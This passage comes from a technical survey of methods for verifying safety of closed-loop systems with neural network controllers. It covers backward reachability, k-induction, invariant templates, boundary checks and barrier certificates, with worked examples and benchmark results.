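2. It asks a mixed-integer solver for the nearest state that could miss the goal, using the exact ReLU network and piecewise-linear bounds on the plant.
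3. It draws a ball around the sample with that distance as its radius. No state inside the ball can miss the goal.
4. It repeats this for more samples and takes the union of the balls.

Sidrane and Tumova measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable, so the balls are cubes.

In the loop with x² + u, the sample 0.3 moves to −0.21. The nearest state that does not move into [−0.5, 0.5] lies just below −0.707, so the exact ball around the sample runs from −0.707 to about 1.307. With the coarse bounds on x² over [−2, 2], the sample itself might move to −0.7, so the radius would be zero. BURNS therefore needs tight bounds, and Sidrane and Tumova set a relative error tolerance of one millionth.

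Loose bounds make the balls smaller but never unsafe, because they only add states from which the system might miss the goal. The printed lemma for this is correct only if "predecessor" means must-predecessor, a state from which every next state allowed by the bounds is in the goal. The algorithm does compute such states, so a clearer definition is enough to fix the proof. If the solver stops early, the nearest miss it has found may not be the nearest one that exists, so only its proven lower bound on the distance is a safe radius.

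Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot that moves in the plane at constant speed while a network with three layers of ten neurons chooses its heading. They went back seven steps from a rectangular goal and used 10,000 random samples per step to estimate how much of the true set the balls covered.

| Balls per step | Coverage at step 7 | Coverage of all steps combined | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
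| 5 | 34% | 59% | 3.1 minutes |
| 15 | 64% | 88% | 8.5 minutes |
| 25 | 80% | 94% | 13.2 minutes |

A second mixed-integer problem tests whether every state in a given starting square reaches the goal, by looking for a point of the square outside all the balls. Solving it took less than 0.1 seconds. With 15 or 25 balls per step, but not with five, the balls covered one square completely, which proves that the robot reaches the goal from anywhere in it. A second square was not fully covered with any of the numbers of balls tested, but that alone does not prove that any of its states miss the goal.

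The seventh step took about half of the total time or more, because the solver handles all the steps in one problem. Sidrane and Tumova name this as the main limitation. They guarantee that the robot reaches a goal within seven steps. They did not study permanent safety or run a fixpoint test, although their method for checking whether a union of cubes covers a set is what such a test requires.

### Shrinking an outer box around a nonlinear preimage

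In *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (January 2026), Akinwande, Katz and colleagues outlined several algorithms for nonlinear plants but reported no experiments. They defined predecessors in the "must" sense for both goals and obstacles. For obstacles this is too weak, because it misses states from which only some disturbances lead to a collision. If a disturbance can shift the next state by up to 0.1 in either direction, an obstacle 0.1 wide has no must-predecessors, so every starting state would count as safe under the stated condition. The optimisation problem they proposed does find the dangerous states, because it leaves the disturbance as a free variable. Their March paper on FaBRIC corrects the definition by using may-predecessors for obstacles.

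The March paper bounds the plant's equations with polyhedral enclosures. The program picks a grid of points and computes a lower and an upper value at each. It divides the region between the points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and on each takes the convex hull of the lower and upper values at the corners. The union of these hulls contains the graph of the function. For x² with the points −2, 0 and 2, the upper values 4, 0, 4 and the lower values 3, −1, 3 give the bounds 2|x| and 2|x| − 1 used above.

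Their algorithm for outer sets, DRiPy, extends DRIP's repeated refinement to nonlinear plants. Like BReach-MILP, it uses a mixed-integer solver to find a box around the states that might enter the target. It then recomputes the plant's enclosure and the network's bounds over that smaller box. It stops when a round reduces the volume by less than 1%, or after ten rounds.

DRiPy can also solve several steps together, which avoids enclosing each intermediate set in a box. As printed, the two-step version requires the first and middle states to lie in the same region D. An implementation that shrinks D must shrink it separately for each step. For example, if the loop moves the state right by 1 at every step, the states two steps before a target at 0 lie near −2, but the middle states lie near −1. Shrinking D to a box around −2 and requiring the middle states to lie in it too would discard all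 the dangerous starting states.

Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy on a cart with an actuator, a car, and the attitude of an aircraft. The first two have four state variables and the last has six. The table gives their results for the medium-sized controllers over five backward steps. HyBReach-MILP is Rober and colleagues' earlier method for nonlinear plants.

| Plant | HyBReach-MILP: time, volume | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
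|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 2.6 s, 0.157 | 5.2 s, 0.041 |
| Car | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Aircraft | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |

The aircraft's permitted region has a volume of about 593,000. The HyBReach-MILP set fills 63% of it, and DRiPy's refined set fills 0.02%. Part of the difference comes from the 900-second limit on each solver call. HyBReach-MILP often reached this limit, and in those cases the table gives the bound the solver had proved by then. Akinwande and colleagues give no volumes for the true sets, so their figures show a large improvement over HyBReach-MILP but not how much error remains.

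### Three ways to find an inner box

An outer box contains every state that can be in the inner set, so Akinwande and colleagues search inside it for a smaller box. For each candidate, they compute an outer approximation of its next states. If that approximation lies inside the target, every state in the candidate leads there. Recomputing the plant's bounds over the candidate can certify many more states. In the loop with x² + u, the bounds over [−2, 2] certified only two points, but new bounds with grid points at 0 and the ends of the candidate certify the entire true set.

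The three algorithms differ in how they choose candidates:

- SHARP keeps the centre of the outer box and shrinks the sides until the forward test succeeds. It may need many forward tests.
- CRISP samples the outer box and labels each sample by whether it leads into the target. It then takes the largest box inside the convex hull of the successful samples.
- CLEAN takes the largest box that contains no unsuccessful sample. This needs binary variables for every such sample, so it becomes slow when there are many.

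If a candidate from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward test, it becomes the new outer box and the search repeats up to ten times. As in PREMAP, the samples only guide the search and cannot make the result unsound.

The earlier loop f(x) = 4 − 0.5|x| shows why CLEAN can be useful. For the target [1.9, 2.1], the predecessors form two separate pieces, one on each side of zero. The loop maps the centre of the outer box [−4.2, 4.2] to 4, which is outside the target, so SHARP finds nothing. CRISP proposes a box that spans the gap between the pieces, and this box fails the forward test. CLEAN can find one of the two pieces.

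Akinwande and colleagues compared these algorithms with their reimplementation of BURNS. The table shows the time and volume for the medium-sized controllers, again over five steps.

| Plant | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 33 s, 0.000635 | 7 s, 0.0000185 | 9 s, 0.000382 | 7 s, 0.0000024 |
| Car | 1,524 s, no set | 126 s, 0.0059 | 117 s, 0.0343 | 36 s, 0.0147 |
| Aircraft | failed | 18,528 s, 0.000131 | 5,724 s, 0.000668 | 14,280 s, 0.000447 |

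BURNS found the largest set on the cart, but on the car it returned a set of zero volume, and on the aircraft it had trouble finding any sample that reached the goal, even with up to 50 million samples. The new algorithms sample only the outer box, a much smaller region. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to BURNS, because Akinwande and colleagues report the best of ten attempts, while Sidrane and Tumova take the union of many balls.

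The inner sets are also small compared with the goal. The goal has volume 0.16 for the cart and 1 for the other two plants, so CRISP's sets have 0.24%, 3.4% and 0.07% of the goal's volume. Some of this loss may occur because the true backward sets are themselves much smaller than the goal. But a fixpoint proof for safe states needs a backward set at least as large as the set it came from, and these sets are far smaller. Akinwande and colleagues used them to show that the plant reaches a goal in five steps, and did not test for a fixpoint.

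### FaBRIC and the comparison with forward analysis

FaBRIC divides a fixed horizon into F forward steps followed by B backward steps. It proves that the plant reaches its goal by showing that the forward set after F steps lies inside an inner backward set of the goal. It proves that the plant avoids an obstacle by showing that all the forward sets miss the obstacle and that the last one also misses the outer backward sets for the remaining B steps. Akinwande and colleagues used at least three forward steps for every backward one, because backward steps usually take longer to compute.

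The experiments compared FaBRIC with a forward method that uses the same polyhedral enclosures. One forward run can check both properties, whereas FaBRIC needs one run for each. These are the times for the medium-sized controllers.

| Plant | Forward + backward steps | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, obstacle | FaBRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s | 16.7 s |
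| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s | 521 s |
| Aircraft | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s | 10,808 s |

FaBRIC takes about eight times as long as forward analysis to check both properties on the cart, and nearly twice as long on the aircraft. It is faster on the aircraft when checking only obstacle avoidance. On the car, it checks both properties more than twice as fast, and with the largest controller it checks either property alone more than seven times as fast.

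The car result is surprising because FaBRIC replaces only three of the 50 forward steps. It also splits the other 47 into several shorter runs, and the reported times do not separate the effect of the splitting from the effect of going backward. In the benchmark as printed, the car starts at a speed of about 1.5, but the analysed region allows only speeds between −1 and 1, which may be a misprint. If the experiments used both figures, the backward sets would omit dangerous states with speeds above 1, and the obstacle check would be valid only if the car had slowed enough by step 47.

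Zhang and Xu argue that forward analysis is generally better for verifying safety. It can begin from the given starting set, which is usually much smaller than the full range of states, so fewer neurons can switch and the sets stay simpler. Backward analysis usually has to cover the full range because the dangerous starting states are unknown. They recommend backward sets mainly when a forward check fails, to find the starting states responsible and reconstruct the unsafe trajectories.

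For a known starting set and a short horizon, the measurements mostly favor forward analysis. It was faster on the cart and in the obstacle example of Rober and colleagues, although in the obstacle example it raised a false alarm that the backward method avoided. The car results suggest that a few backward steps can help over a longer horizon. None of the FaBRIC runs used backward analysis alone, so they do not compare the two directions over a full horizon.

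Their argument is weaker for permanent safety. An engineer who wants all the permanently safe states has no small starting set to exploit, and the backward recursion only needs to consider states in S. The recursion's result also stays valid if the starting set changes, while a forward proof would have to be rerun for any new starting states.

### What a fixpoint test would need

FaBRIC's guarantees cover 20 steps (2 seconds) for the cart, 50 steps (10 seconds) for the car and 10 steps (1 second) for the aircraft. Akinwande and colleagues ran no fixpoint test, but the forward test they apply to inner boxes could serve as one. If the target is the candidate box itself and the test succeeds, the box is invariant.

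The loop with x² + u passes this test when the safe set is [−0.5, 0.5]. With grid points at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the upper bound on x² is |x|/2 and the lower bound is |x|/2 − 1/16. The next state therefore lies between −0.3125 and 0.25. This range is inside the safe set even though the bounds are not exact, so every state in the safe set is permanently safe.

FaBRIC could also prove permanent safety if its goal were invariant and did not overlap the obstacle. The plant would avoid the obstacle on the way to the goal and then stay in the goal forever. In all three benchmarks the goal and the obstacle are separate, but none of the goals is invariant. The cart's goal, for instance, allows positions from 0.5 to 1.5 and speeds from −0.5 to 0.5, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. From position 1.5 and speed 0.5, the cart moves to 1.55, which is outside the goal. No controller can prevent this, because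 in the benchmark's equations the next position depends only on the current position and speed, not on the current command. The goals for the car and the aircraft are not invariant for the same reason.

A box fits the set poorly because it allows the same speeds at every position, while a cart near the edge has to move more slowly than one in the middle to stop in time. SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN each return a single box, so they cannot describe an invariant set for the cart with more than one speed. A union of boxes can approximate the set from inside, as BURNS does for goals, but the corners of the boxes cause the same difficulty unless the time step is long enough for the cart to move past them. Polytopes with sloping sides avoid this difficulty because the permitted speed can decrease gradually towards the edge.

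## Proving permanent safety without computing backward sets, 2020 to 2026

A forward test can prove that a box is invariant without a single backward step. Several methods use only such tests. Someone proposes a set I, and a verifier searches it for a state that leaves in one step. The set proves that every state in X0, the set of starting states, is permanently safe if it meets three conditions:

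1. I contains X0.
2. I lies inside S.
3. I is closed under f, meaning that f sends every state of I back into I.

In the running example, S is [−2, 2], with f(x) = 0 for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 1.5x for x < 0. The shrinking recursion never decides whether X0 = [0.5, 1] is safe, but the set I = [0, 2] satisfies all three conditions for it. For the third condition, the verifier searches [0, 2] for an x with f(x) < 0 or f(x) > 2 and finds none, because f(x) = 0 there.

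If I is a polyhedron, checking the third condition takes one query per inequality, and each query covers a single step. This avoids computing preimages or comparing unions, but finding I is difficult. When the check fails, the verifier returns a state in I whose next state is outside I. Sometimes a larger candidate passes. For example, [0.5, 1] fails but [0, 1] passes.

Another way to repair a candidate is to remove every state whose next state is outside it. Repeating this from I = S reproduces the backward recursion, giving K(1), then K(2), and so on. Proposing a candidate therefore saves work only if it skips some of these rounds.

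### k-induction

The k-induction method works with S itself and needs no candidate. It shows that k safe states in a row are always followed by another safe state. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses it in a tool called whiRL 2.0, which alternates between two searches. The first looks for a violation within k steps of a starting state. The second, the inductive step, looks for a run of k safe states, beginning at any state, that is followed by an unsafe one. If the first search finds a violation, the property is false. If neither search finds anything, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool increases k by one and tries again.

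For a deterministic closed loop, the inductive step is the same as the fixpoint check of the backward recursion. K(k−1) is the set of states that begin a run of k safe states, meaning that the system stays in S now and for the next k − 1 steps. The inductive step succeeds if the system also stays in S at the following step from every state in K(k−1), which means that K(k−1) lies inside K(k). Since K(k) always lies inside K(k−1), the step succeeds at depth k exactly when K(k) = K(k−1).

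The two-variable loop follows x1' = x2 and x2' = −0.5 · ReLU(x1) + 0.25 · ReLU(−x1), and must keep |x1| ≤ 1. The proof succeeds at depth 2 because the loop's recursion stops with K(2) = K(1). It fails at depth 1 because the state (0, 5) meets the requirement but the next x1 is 5.

The inductive step fails on the running example at every depth k. The state −2(2/3)^(k−1) reaches −2, which is still allowed, after k − 1 steps and then moves to −3. For k = 3, the run is −0.889, −1.333, −2, −3. The always-property holds from [0, 2], and no trajectory from there visits these negative states, but the inductive step still includes them. A common refinement that ignores runs with repeated states guarantees an answer for finite-state systems, but it doesn't help here because all the states in the run differ. Using [0, 2] in place of S makes the proof succeed at k = 1.

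With disturbances, a successful inductive step still implies K(k) = K(k−1), but the converse no longer holds. In the running example with disturbances of up to 0.25, the recursion stops because K(4) is empty, but the inductive step still fails at every depth. This is because a disturbance of zero can hold the state at 0 for any number of steps before four disturbances of −0.25 drive it out of S. The recursion removes a state as soon as one sequence of disturbances leads to a violation, whereas k-induction must consider every run that has been safe so far.

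### What whiRL 2.0 proved

Amir and colleagues tested three controllers from computer networking and used k-induction to prove safety for only one, Pensieve, which chooses the resolution for the next few seconds of a video. They wanted Pensieve to lower the resolution when downloads are slow and little video is left in the buffer, but they proved a weaker property, that some lower resolution scores above the highest one in those conditions. The proof used k = 1 and took about 20 minutes.

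The paper gives the formula for the inductive step only for liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. For Pensieve, k = 1 could therefore mean either that no state meeting the assumptions is bad, or that no safe state meeting them leads to a bad state. The formal property also covers only download times from 4 to 15 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds.

Aurora, a neural network with 30 inputs and 48 hidden neurons, sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. Amir and colleagues proved that it eventually raises the rate if conditions stay excellent and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. To prove such liveness properties, which state that a good event eventually happens, the tool searches for k consecutive states without that event. It found no such sequence for the first property at k = 2, after a few seconds, or for the second at k = 5,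 after about 4.5 hours. Aurora therefore raises the rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions while conditions are excellent, and lowers it at least once in any five while they are poor.

The properties differ, so depth alone may not explain the gap in time. But each additional step adds another copy of the network to the query, which can make the running time grow exponentially. Each input repeats most of the measurements in the one before, and the tool uses this overlap to limit the growth.

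whiRL 2.0 also searches for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. For Aurora, one of these is a limit on how far a single decision can cut the rate in excellent conditions. It is useful information about the controller, but it concerns one call of the network and so establishes output safety only.

### Templates

A template fixes the form of the candidate and leaves some numbers open. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) applied templates to networks with memory. Its simplest example has one memory value v, which starts at 0 and becomes ReLU(v + x) after each input x between −3 and 3. The template is v ≤ α(t − 1) at step t, with α left open. With α = 3, the bound holds at the start, and if v ≤ 3(t − 1) at step t, the next value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1.

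The program finds α by binary search, raising it when the verifier refutes the bound and lowering it when the bound holds but is too loose to prove the property. Each query needs only one copy of the network, with the memory as an ordinary input whose range the template limits. On a small speaker-recognition network, the method took 2.5 seconds for 180 time steps, while an earlier tool that copies the network for every step had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks of about 220 neurons, the method settled 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries.

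These proofs cover a fixed number of steps because the bound grows with t. Permanent safety needs a constant bound, which the example lacks because an input of 3 at every step increases v without limit. If the memory kept only half its value at each step, v would become ReLU(0.5v + x), and the bound v ≤ 6 would hold forever because 0.5 · 6 + 3 = 6.

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) encloses the states reachable from X0 in template polyhedra, whose faces have chosen directions, and uses mixed-integer programming to place the faces. If the enclosure is closed under the loop and lies inside S, it proves permanent safety. In the running example, X0 = [0.5, 1] moves to 0 and stays there. The smallest interval containing X0 and 0 is [0, 1], which is invariant, so working forward finds a proof immediately.

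### Checking only the boundary

In discrete time, a state deep inside a set can jump out of it in one step, so a verifier must check the whole set. A continuous trajectory must cross the boundary to leave the set, so by Nagumo's theorem a verifier only needs to check that the velocity at every boundary point is directed inward or along the boundary.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, test whether a box is invariant by using affine bounds on the network to bound the velocity on each face. If the velocity cannot point outward on any face, the box is invariant under every disturbance within the stated limits. They then treat the box's lower and upper bounds in each dimension as the state of a larger system. Running that system forward from an invariant box gives smaller and smaller invariant boxes, and running it backward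 gives larger ones until the test fails.

They also use skewed boxes, which help with the cart problem from the previous section. Suppose a cart has position p, speed v and acceleration −2p − 3v. The box |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 is not invariant, because at p = 1 any positive speed carries the cart out. But 2p + v changes at the rate −(2p + v), and p + v changes at the rate −2(p + v). Both shrink towards zero, so the skewed box |2p + v| ≤ 1, |p + v| ≤ 1 is invariant.

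The test case has eight state variables and two vehicles, one following the other. A network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader. The program verified the first skewed box in 0.38 seconds and computed a nested family of 93 boxes in about 40 seconds. Within the first box, the leader stays within 0.06 units of its resting position in each direction, while the obstacles that the network learned to avoid are more than 3 units away. The verification therefore proves that the vehicles stay near their resting point once they are there, but not that the leader avoids the obstacles on the way.

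The boundary check can be exact for a linear plant and a piecewise-affine network. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, cut each face of a polytope along the lines where the network changes its affine formula. The velocity is affine on each piece, so its outward component at any point is a weighted average of the values at the corners. The polytope is therefore invariant exactly when the outward component is not positive at any corner of any piece. A similar condition covers polytopes cut out of the set as obstacles.

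Only regions that touch the boundary matter, but their number still grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 16 hidden neurons, the program found 37 regions and took 6 seconds for two state variables, and found 8,120 regions and took 1,629 seconds for eight. Wider networks also take longer. For a robot with two state variables and a network of 512 hidden neurons, the program took 4,541 seconds. The tables list these computing times but not which sets passed.

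### Reusing a safety proof from control theory

For some plants, engineers have already proved which commands are safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present VerSAILLE, a method that transfers such a proof to a neural network. The method starts with a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of commands in each state. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations, shows that the plant always stays safe under any controller that obeys the envelope. This proof includes an invariant set.

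An existing tool uses the proof to derive a formula specifying which commands the envelope permits in each state. VerSAILLE then uses a verifier to search for a state in the invariant set where the network's command violates this formula. If none exists, the permanent guarantee also applies to the network, including during the continuous motion between commands. The query contains no differential equations and only one call to the network.

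The choice of invariant set affects the query's answer. In the running example, the plant's next state is 1.5x + u. If the invariant set is [0, 2] and the envelope permits every command with 0 ≤ 1.5x + u ≤ 2, the network satisfies it, because it returns −1.5x for these states, which makes the next state 0. If the invariant set is instead all of S and the envelope permits every command with −2 ≤ 1.5x + u ≤ 2, the envelope is also safe, since u = −1.5x satisfies it everywhere. But the network violates this envelope at x = −1.5, so the query fails even though every start in [0, 2] is safe.

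Real envelopes usually involve products of variables and many cases, which ordinary network verifiers do not support. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, splits such a query into linear ones. In their aircraft study, it produced about 19,000 queries, while simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion. Mosaic first encloses the nonlinear conditions between linear bounds. Wherever these bounds show a possible violation, it checks the original condition exactly, using the network's affine formula in that region.

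The study covered networks of 270 ReLU neurons each that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. With the other aircraft in level flight, two of the eight cases passed, those where the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". Each took about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" case passed only because of the exact check, since the linear bounds alone gave false violations. The other six cases failed, and listing all their unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one encounter, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

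The two positive results leave out "clear of conflict" advisories and hold only for level flight. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found violations in those two cases too. The concrete encounters show that these networks are unsafe, although violating an envelope does not by itself prove that a collision will follow.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h that describes an invariant set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0. As before, the set must contain the starting states, exclude the unsafe ones and be closed under the motion. In the running example, h(x) = 1 − |x − 1| is a certificate because it is non-negative exactly on [0, 2]. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute it, and larger networks can describe much more complicated sets.

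Researchers often train a network to act as h, but training doesn't guarantee that the network is correct. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for continuous-time systems, where f(x) is now the velocity. In each region where the network is affine, h has a constant gradient w. If the boundary h(x) = 0 passes through the region, the test requires w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point there, so h never decreases as the system moves from the boundary.

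The kinks where regions meet are difficult to check because h has no gradient there. An earlier exact test examined every combination of regions that meet at a point, up to 2^n − 1 combinations for n regions. Ren and colleagues prove that checking the regions one at a time is enough, provided that h is zero only on the boundary and the set has no isolated points or other parts without an interior. Their program finds one region on the boundary by bisection, then follows the boundary into neighbouring regions, much as Reachable Polyhedral Marching does for whole networks. It is guaranteed to find every region on the boundary only if the boundary is connected.

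The experiments covered 24 certificates for systems with two to six state variables, confirming 17 and refuting seven. The fastest check took about 4 seconds, while a 20-neuron certificate for the six-variable system took 5.5 hours. Refuting a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe, because a different h may still prove it safe. The ReLU network in these experiments is the certificate, not a controller. A network controller would have to be part of f, and its own kinks would make the check harder.

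Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, reach much larger systems by assuming more about them. They work in discrete time and require the system to be monotone, so that increasing any state variable or input never decreases any variable at the next step. Traffic often behaves this way, since more cars on one road now do not mean fewer cars elsewhere later. The unsafe set must be upper closed, which means that every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. Under these assumptions, they prove that the system is safe exactly when a monotone barrier certificate exists. (Their function is high for unsafe states, so its sign is the reverse of h above.)

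Monotonicity saves work because the highest corner of a box is its worst case. With y = −x, the running example becomes y' = 1.5 · ReLU(y), which never decreases as y increases. The loop cannot exceed the upper limit on x after the start, so it can only become unsafe if y > 2. The state y = 0 maps to 0, so by monotonicity every y ≤ 0 stays at or below 0. One evaluation of the loop therefore proves that every x in [0, 2] is permanently safe.

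Alavi and colleagues train a monotone network as the certificate and use a simulator to check it at selected corners. They report proofs for an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. With suitable partitions, the number of simulator queries grows linearly with the number of state variables. Their certificates can also use k-induction, which requires that if the function stays low for K steps, it also stays low at the next.

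The user has to know from the physics or the design that the system is monotone, because the simulator does not establish this. Many feedback loops are not monotone. In the two-variable loop, increasing x1 decreases the next x2, and any controller that slows a cart as it nears the edge has the same effect. Alavi and colleagues note that every system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, as Harapanahalli and colleagues do with the ends of their boxes. But the larger system can include motions that the original never makes, so a safe system can fail the test.

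### Comparison with the backward recursion

| Method | What the user supplies besides the system and S | What a failed check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backward recursion | nothing | a removed state violates the requirement within k steps |
| One-step check | a candidate set | some state leaves the candidate |
| k-induction | nothing | k safe steps do not guarantee another |
| VerSAILLE | a control envelope with a safety proof | the network breaks the envelope |
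| ReLU barrier certificate | a trained certificate | this certificate is wrong |
| Monotone certificate | knowledge that the system is monotone | no proof yet, unless a simulation violates the requirement |

The backward recursion gives the most informative failures and, when it stops, the largest certified region. k-induction avoids computing this region, so it can confirm a given X0 but does not identify the other safe states. The remaining methods certify only the proposed or trained set. This set may be much smaller than the maximal invariant set, as with the vehicles near their resting point, but it is enough if it contains X0.

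A good candidate invariant set can avoid much of the region-by-region computation that exact backward methods require. Teuber and colleagues argue that computing preimages alone would lose the efficiency they gain by restricting the query to an invariant set. But this comparison doesn't count the work of finding the set. Their aircraft study used an envelope that other researchers had already designed and proved safe, and many plants have no such envelope.

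The two approaches can be combined. A few backward steps can produce a candidate set for a one-step check, and backward steps can also enlarge an invariant set found by working forward. In the running example, one backward step enlarges the forward enclosure [0, 1] to [0, 2].
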